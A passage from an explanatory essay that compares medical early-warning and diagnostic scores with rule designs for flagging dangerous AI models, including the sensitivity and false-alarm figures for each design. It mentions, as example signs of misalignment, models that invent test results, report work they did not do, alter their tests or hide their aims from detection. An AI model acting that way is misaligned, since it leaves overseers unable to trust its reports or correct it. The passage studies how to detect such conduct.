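Researchers have tested NEWS2 and its predecessor far more thoroughly than anyone has tested an AI checklist, and the results vary widely. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) examined 100,362 admissions to a Birmingham hospital, using the first score of each day and excluding patients with a decision against resuscitation. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality* pooled studies of patients with infections, and *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool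 for ambulance transport requests* examined patients for whom health professionals had requested an ambulance. All figures below are for a total score of five or more.

| Source | What the score had to predict | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, one random set of readings per stay | Death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours | 70.5% | about 7% |
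| Pankhurst and colleagues | Death or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours | 46.2% | 5.2% |
| *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality* | Death of patients with infections | 80% | 50% |
| *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* | Death within one day | 61.9% | 24.0% |

A developer that measured how well its checklist worked on its own models therefore could not assume that it would work as well on another company's, even with the same signs and cut-off. Results also depend on how alerts are counted. Jarvis and colleagues got 70.5% when they used one random set of readings per stay, but 93.6% when they counted any alert from the previous 24 hours. Repeated checks catch more cases but also produce more alerts.

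In Birmingham, staff would have had to review 52 patients with a total score of five or more to find one who died or went to intensive care within a day. Also reviewing patients with red readings would have raised sensitivity only to 49.7% and required about 400 extra reviews for each extra patient found. If every score of five or more had led to an hour-long review, the hospital would have needed almost eight full-time clinicians for every 100 patients. Pankhurst and colleagues warn that so many alerts could take staff away from patients they would have noticed in other ways.

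But a mediocre rule can still be better than the alternatives. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other early-warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. Relying only on single "red flags" is less sensitive and less specific, according to *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration*, guidance from the RCGP, Britain's college of family doctors.

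The College wanted a national score mainly because hospitals had been using different ones, which confused staff who moved between hospitals. Bryan Williams, who led the work, recalls that designing the score was fairly easy compared with persuading people to give up their own. AI companies also use different thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue for common minimum thresholds because outsiders can't easily compare the current ones or check whether a model has crossed them. A rule that every company used might do more good than a slightly better one used only by the company that invented it.

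### Major and minor signs

Acute rheumatic fever, an immune reaction to a streptococcal infection, can permanently damage the heart. In 1944 the American doctor T. Duckett Jones divided its signs into major and minor ones. MSD Manuals' *Modified Jones Criteria for a First Episode of Acute Rheumatic Fever (ARF)* reproduces the current version, in which the major signs are an inflamed heart, several inflamed joints, involuntary movements (chorea), a particular rash, and lumps under the skin. The minor signs are several aching joints, fever, blood-test results showing raised inflammation, and a delay in the heart's electrical signal. A diagnosis requires evidence of a streptococcal infection and either two major signs or one major and two minor signs.

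This is a weighted score with two extra conditions. If a major sign is worth two points and a minor sign one, the patient needs four points, at least one major sign, and evidence of infection. Four minor signs make four points but don't qualify. BMJ Best Practice notes that patients with chorea don't need evidence of infection.

The criteria prevent double counting, a problem most checklists ignore. If inflamed joints count as a major sign, aching joints can't also count as a minor one. Likewise, the delayed electrical signal can't count as a minor sign if an inflamed heart already counts as a major one. A checklist for AI could similarly give only one point when a model invents test results and reports work it hasn't done in the same incident.

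The criteria also depend on the base rate. As rheumatic fever became rarer in the United States, experts made its criteria stricter, which reduced false alarms but led doctors elsewhere to miss cases, according to *In Search of the Holy Grail* (McMillan, Rafeek and colleagues, 2021). Since 2015 there have been two lists. The stricter one is for populations with fewer than two cases a year per 100,000 children aged 5 to 14, according to *Primary health care approach to rheumatic heart disease management*. In other populations, a single inflamed joint can count as a major sign. AI developers could set a lower threshold for models that they train in a new way, but unlike doctors, who can count cases, they would have to guess the base rate.

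Even a well-known medical score, such as the Jones criteria for acute rheumatic fever, may have little evidence behind it. *Diagnostic test accuracy of simplified algorithms for diagnosing acute rheumatic fever*, a systematic review, found only three eligible studies. It estimated that the modified criteria, used without ultrasound of the heart, had a sensitivity of 79% and produced no false positives. *Specificity of the modified Jones criteria* (2024) notes that nobody had yet evaluated the 2015 version prospectively, by following patients forward in time. Jones meant the criteria to serve only until someone found the cause of the disease or a specific test for it, and doctors still have no such test.

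### Points or an override?

In the AI example, the formula for the best weights makes the decisive sign worth about 1.6 ordinary ones. Suppose the developer rounds this up to two points, gives each ordinary sign one point, and responds to any model with at least three points. This rule catches 95.7% of dangerous models and flags 1.8% of safe ones. It produces slightly fewer false alarms than the override, with almost the same sensitivity.

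With the blind spot, however, the weighted rule catches only 76.6% of dangerous models, and the override catches 84.6%. A model in the blind spot can show the decisive sign but none of the others, so it gets two points under the weighted rule and passes.

The two rules differ only on models that show the decisive sign and no others. If there is no blind spot, such a model has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, because almost every dangerous model would also show at least one of the six ordinary signs. If there is a blind spot, the chance is 61%. A developer that gives the decisive sign two points is therefore relying on its other tests to work. Since it can't know that they do, the override seems the better choice, even though it raises about two or three more false alarms for every 1,000 models.

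### Screening first

A developer could investigate any model with at least one sign and act only if a full assessment confirms the danger. Suppose the assessment catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the six signs. Together the two stages catch 94.9% of dangerous models and flag 4.7% of safe ones. But nearly half of the safe models, 445 out of 950, would need the full assessment.

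Investigating only models with at least two signs would require far fewer assessments, and only 109 safe models would need one. The two stages would still catch 94.0% of dangerous models and flag only 1.1% of safe ones. Both rates are better than those of the plain count of three.

An assessment can't catch dangerous models that the screen doesn't send to it. With the blind spot, the "any one" screen and the assessment together catch only 75.9% of dangerous models, even if the blind spot doesn't affect the assessment. A weak first stage could also miss many cases of rheumatic fever. In the systematic review, a simplified method that used only what a community clinic can observe had a sensitivity of 66%, compared with 84% for the full set of tests at a national hospital. If clinics referred only the patients whom the simplified method identified, about a third of the cases would never reach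 the hospital.

Hospitals need a screen because they have thousands of patients. A company that releases a few frontier models a year could probably assess each one in full and use the screen for minor updates. The 95% figure is optimistic, though. In Jeong's proposed framework for diagnosing AI models, a full diagnosis needs five layers of evidence. Only the first, scans of a model's internal workings, is complete. The second is partly developed, and the other three are still concepts.

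### A list that prompts questions

A *safety case* is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The list would tell the writers what to explain, but no number of signs would decide the outcome, and reviewers could consider evidence that a tally would leave out. Suppose a model altered its tests twice. The developer might argue that a faulty tool caused both incidents, and show that the alterations stopped when engineers repaired the tool in a copy of the model. A reviewer could then ask whether the repair also made the alterations harder to detect.

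Some AI researchers already use lists in a similar way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds for AI that does AI research, which 20 experts discussed at a two-day workshop. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. To tell when a company is near this threshold, the paper suggests tracking how much code the agents write, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful staff find them. It doesn't specify how many indicators would be enough, and it describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

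A safety case, like Anthropic's affirmative case, can cover dangers that aren't on the list. But nobody can calculate its sensitivity, and a company under pressure can accept a weak argument because it is well written, and the writer may be an AI model. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

A default rule would restore some of a checklist's discipline. For example, a developer could promise to treat a model as dangerous if an outside reviewer finds that any listed sign still lacks a good explanation after 30 days. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving a sign unexplained.

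### Which rule for which decision

When a capability consists of necessary steps, the natural rule requires every step but allows different ways of completing each one. Anterola and colleagues model cyberattacks this way. An attacker might get in by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving access, or by exploiting a software flaw. If phishing works 30% of the time and the exploit works 40% of the time, independently, an attacker who tries both gets in 58% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). If the attacker must then spread through the network and steal the data, and each of these steps works half the time, the whole attack succeeds 14.5% of the time (0.58 × 0.5 × 0.5).

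A rule of "any three of these four abilities" would be wrong here because it would flag a model that can get in both ways and spread through the network but can't steal anything. A rule that requires at least one way in, plus both spreading and stealing, would not flag that model.

Imperfect tests are the biggest problem with such a rule. Suppose an attack has five steps, a model can do all of them, and each test has a 90% chance of revealing the ability. A rule that requires the model to pass all five tests would flag it only 59% of the time. Requiring any four would flag it 92% of the time, but would also flag models that can't do one of the steps. It may be better to assume the model can do a step until there is good evidence that it can't.

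The signs of misalignment are alternatives, so a count suits them better. A decisive sign should override the count, and one incident should not be scored twice. But the models that hide their aims best will show the fewest signs, and a developer can train the easiest signs away. The count should therefore be used only to raise concern about a model, never to clear it. If a model shows no signs, its developer should still have to make a safety case and explain in it why the tests would have revealed any problem.

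A low bar for investigating and a higher one for costly action also seem sensible. The earlier formula, C / (C + M), sets the bar by comparing a response's cost with the harm it would prevent. If closer monitoring costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm from a dangerous model, it is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. A pause that costs 50 units and would prevent 500 is worthwhile only above about 9%.

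But the order can reverse when monitoring can't stop the worst outcomes. If a pause would then prevent 10,000 units of harm, it is worthwhile above 0.5%, a lower bar than for monitoring. A more expensive response needs a higher bar only if it costs more per unit of harm prevented. Someone who expects a catastrophe that monitoring would detect too late has good reason to reject the usual order. For more limited harms, a company can reasonably investigate on one or two signs and wait for three, or for a decisive one, before it pauses.

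The table compares the six designs using figures from the invented example. The blind-spot figures assume that only an override's decisive sign can reveal a model in the blind spot.

| Design | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Caught with the blind spot | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count: any 3 of 6 | 93.0% | 1.6% | 74.4% | Anyone can check it, and it needs no weights | Treats a break-in and a careless report as equals |
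| Count with a core sign: any 3, including 1 of 2 core signs | 87.1% | 1.3% | 69.7% | Fewer false alarms, if nearly every dangerous model shows a core sign | Clears any dangerous model that lacks the core signs |
| Count with an override: any 3, or the decisive sign | 95.8% | 2.1% | 84.6% | Can catch models that the other signs miss | Many false alarms if the decisive sign isn't rare in safe models |
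| Weighted score: 3 points, with 2 for the decisive sign | 95.7% | 1.8% | 76.6% | The most accurate use of the signs, if the weights are right | Nobody knows the weights, and a lone decisive sign isn't enough |
| Screen, then assessment: any 1 sign, then a full review | 94.9% | 4.7% | 75.9% | Costly action waits for better evidence | Nearly half of safe models need a review, and models without signs never get one |
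| Safety case with a list of questions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Can deal with context, causes and dangers that aren't on the list | No fixed cut-off, so it depends on honest writers and independent reviewers |
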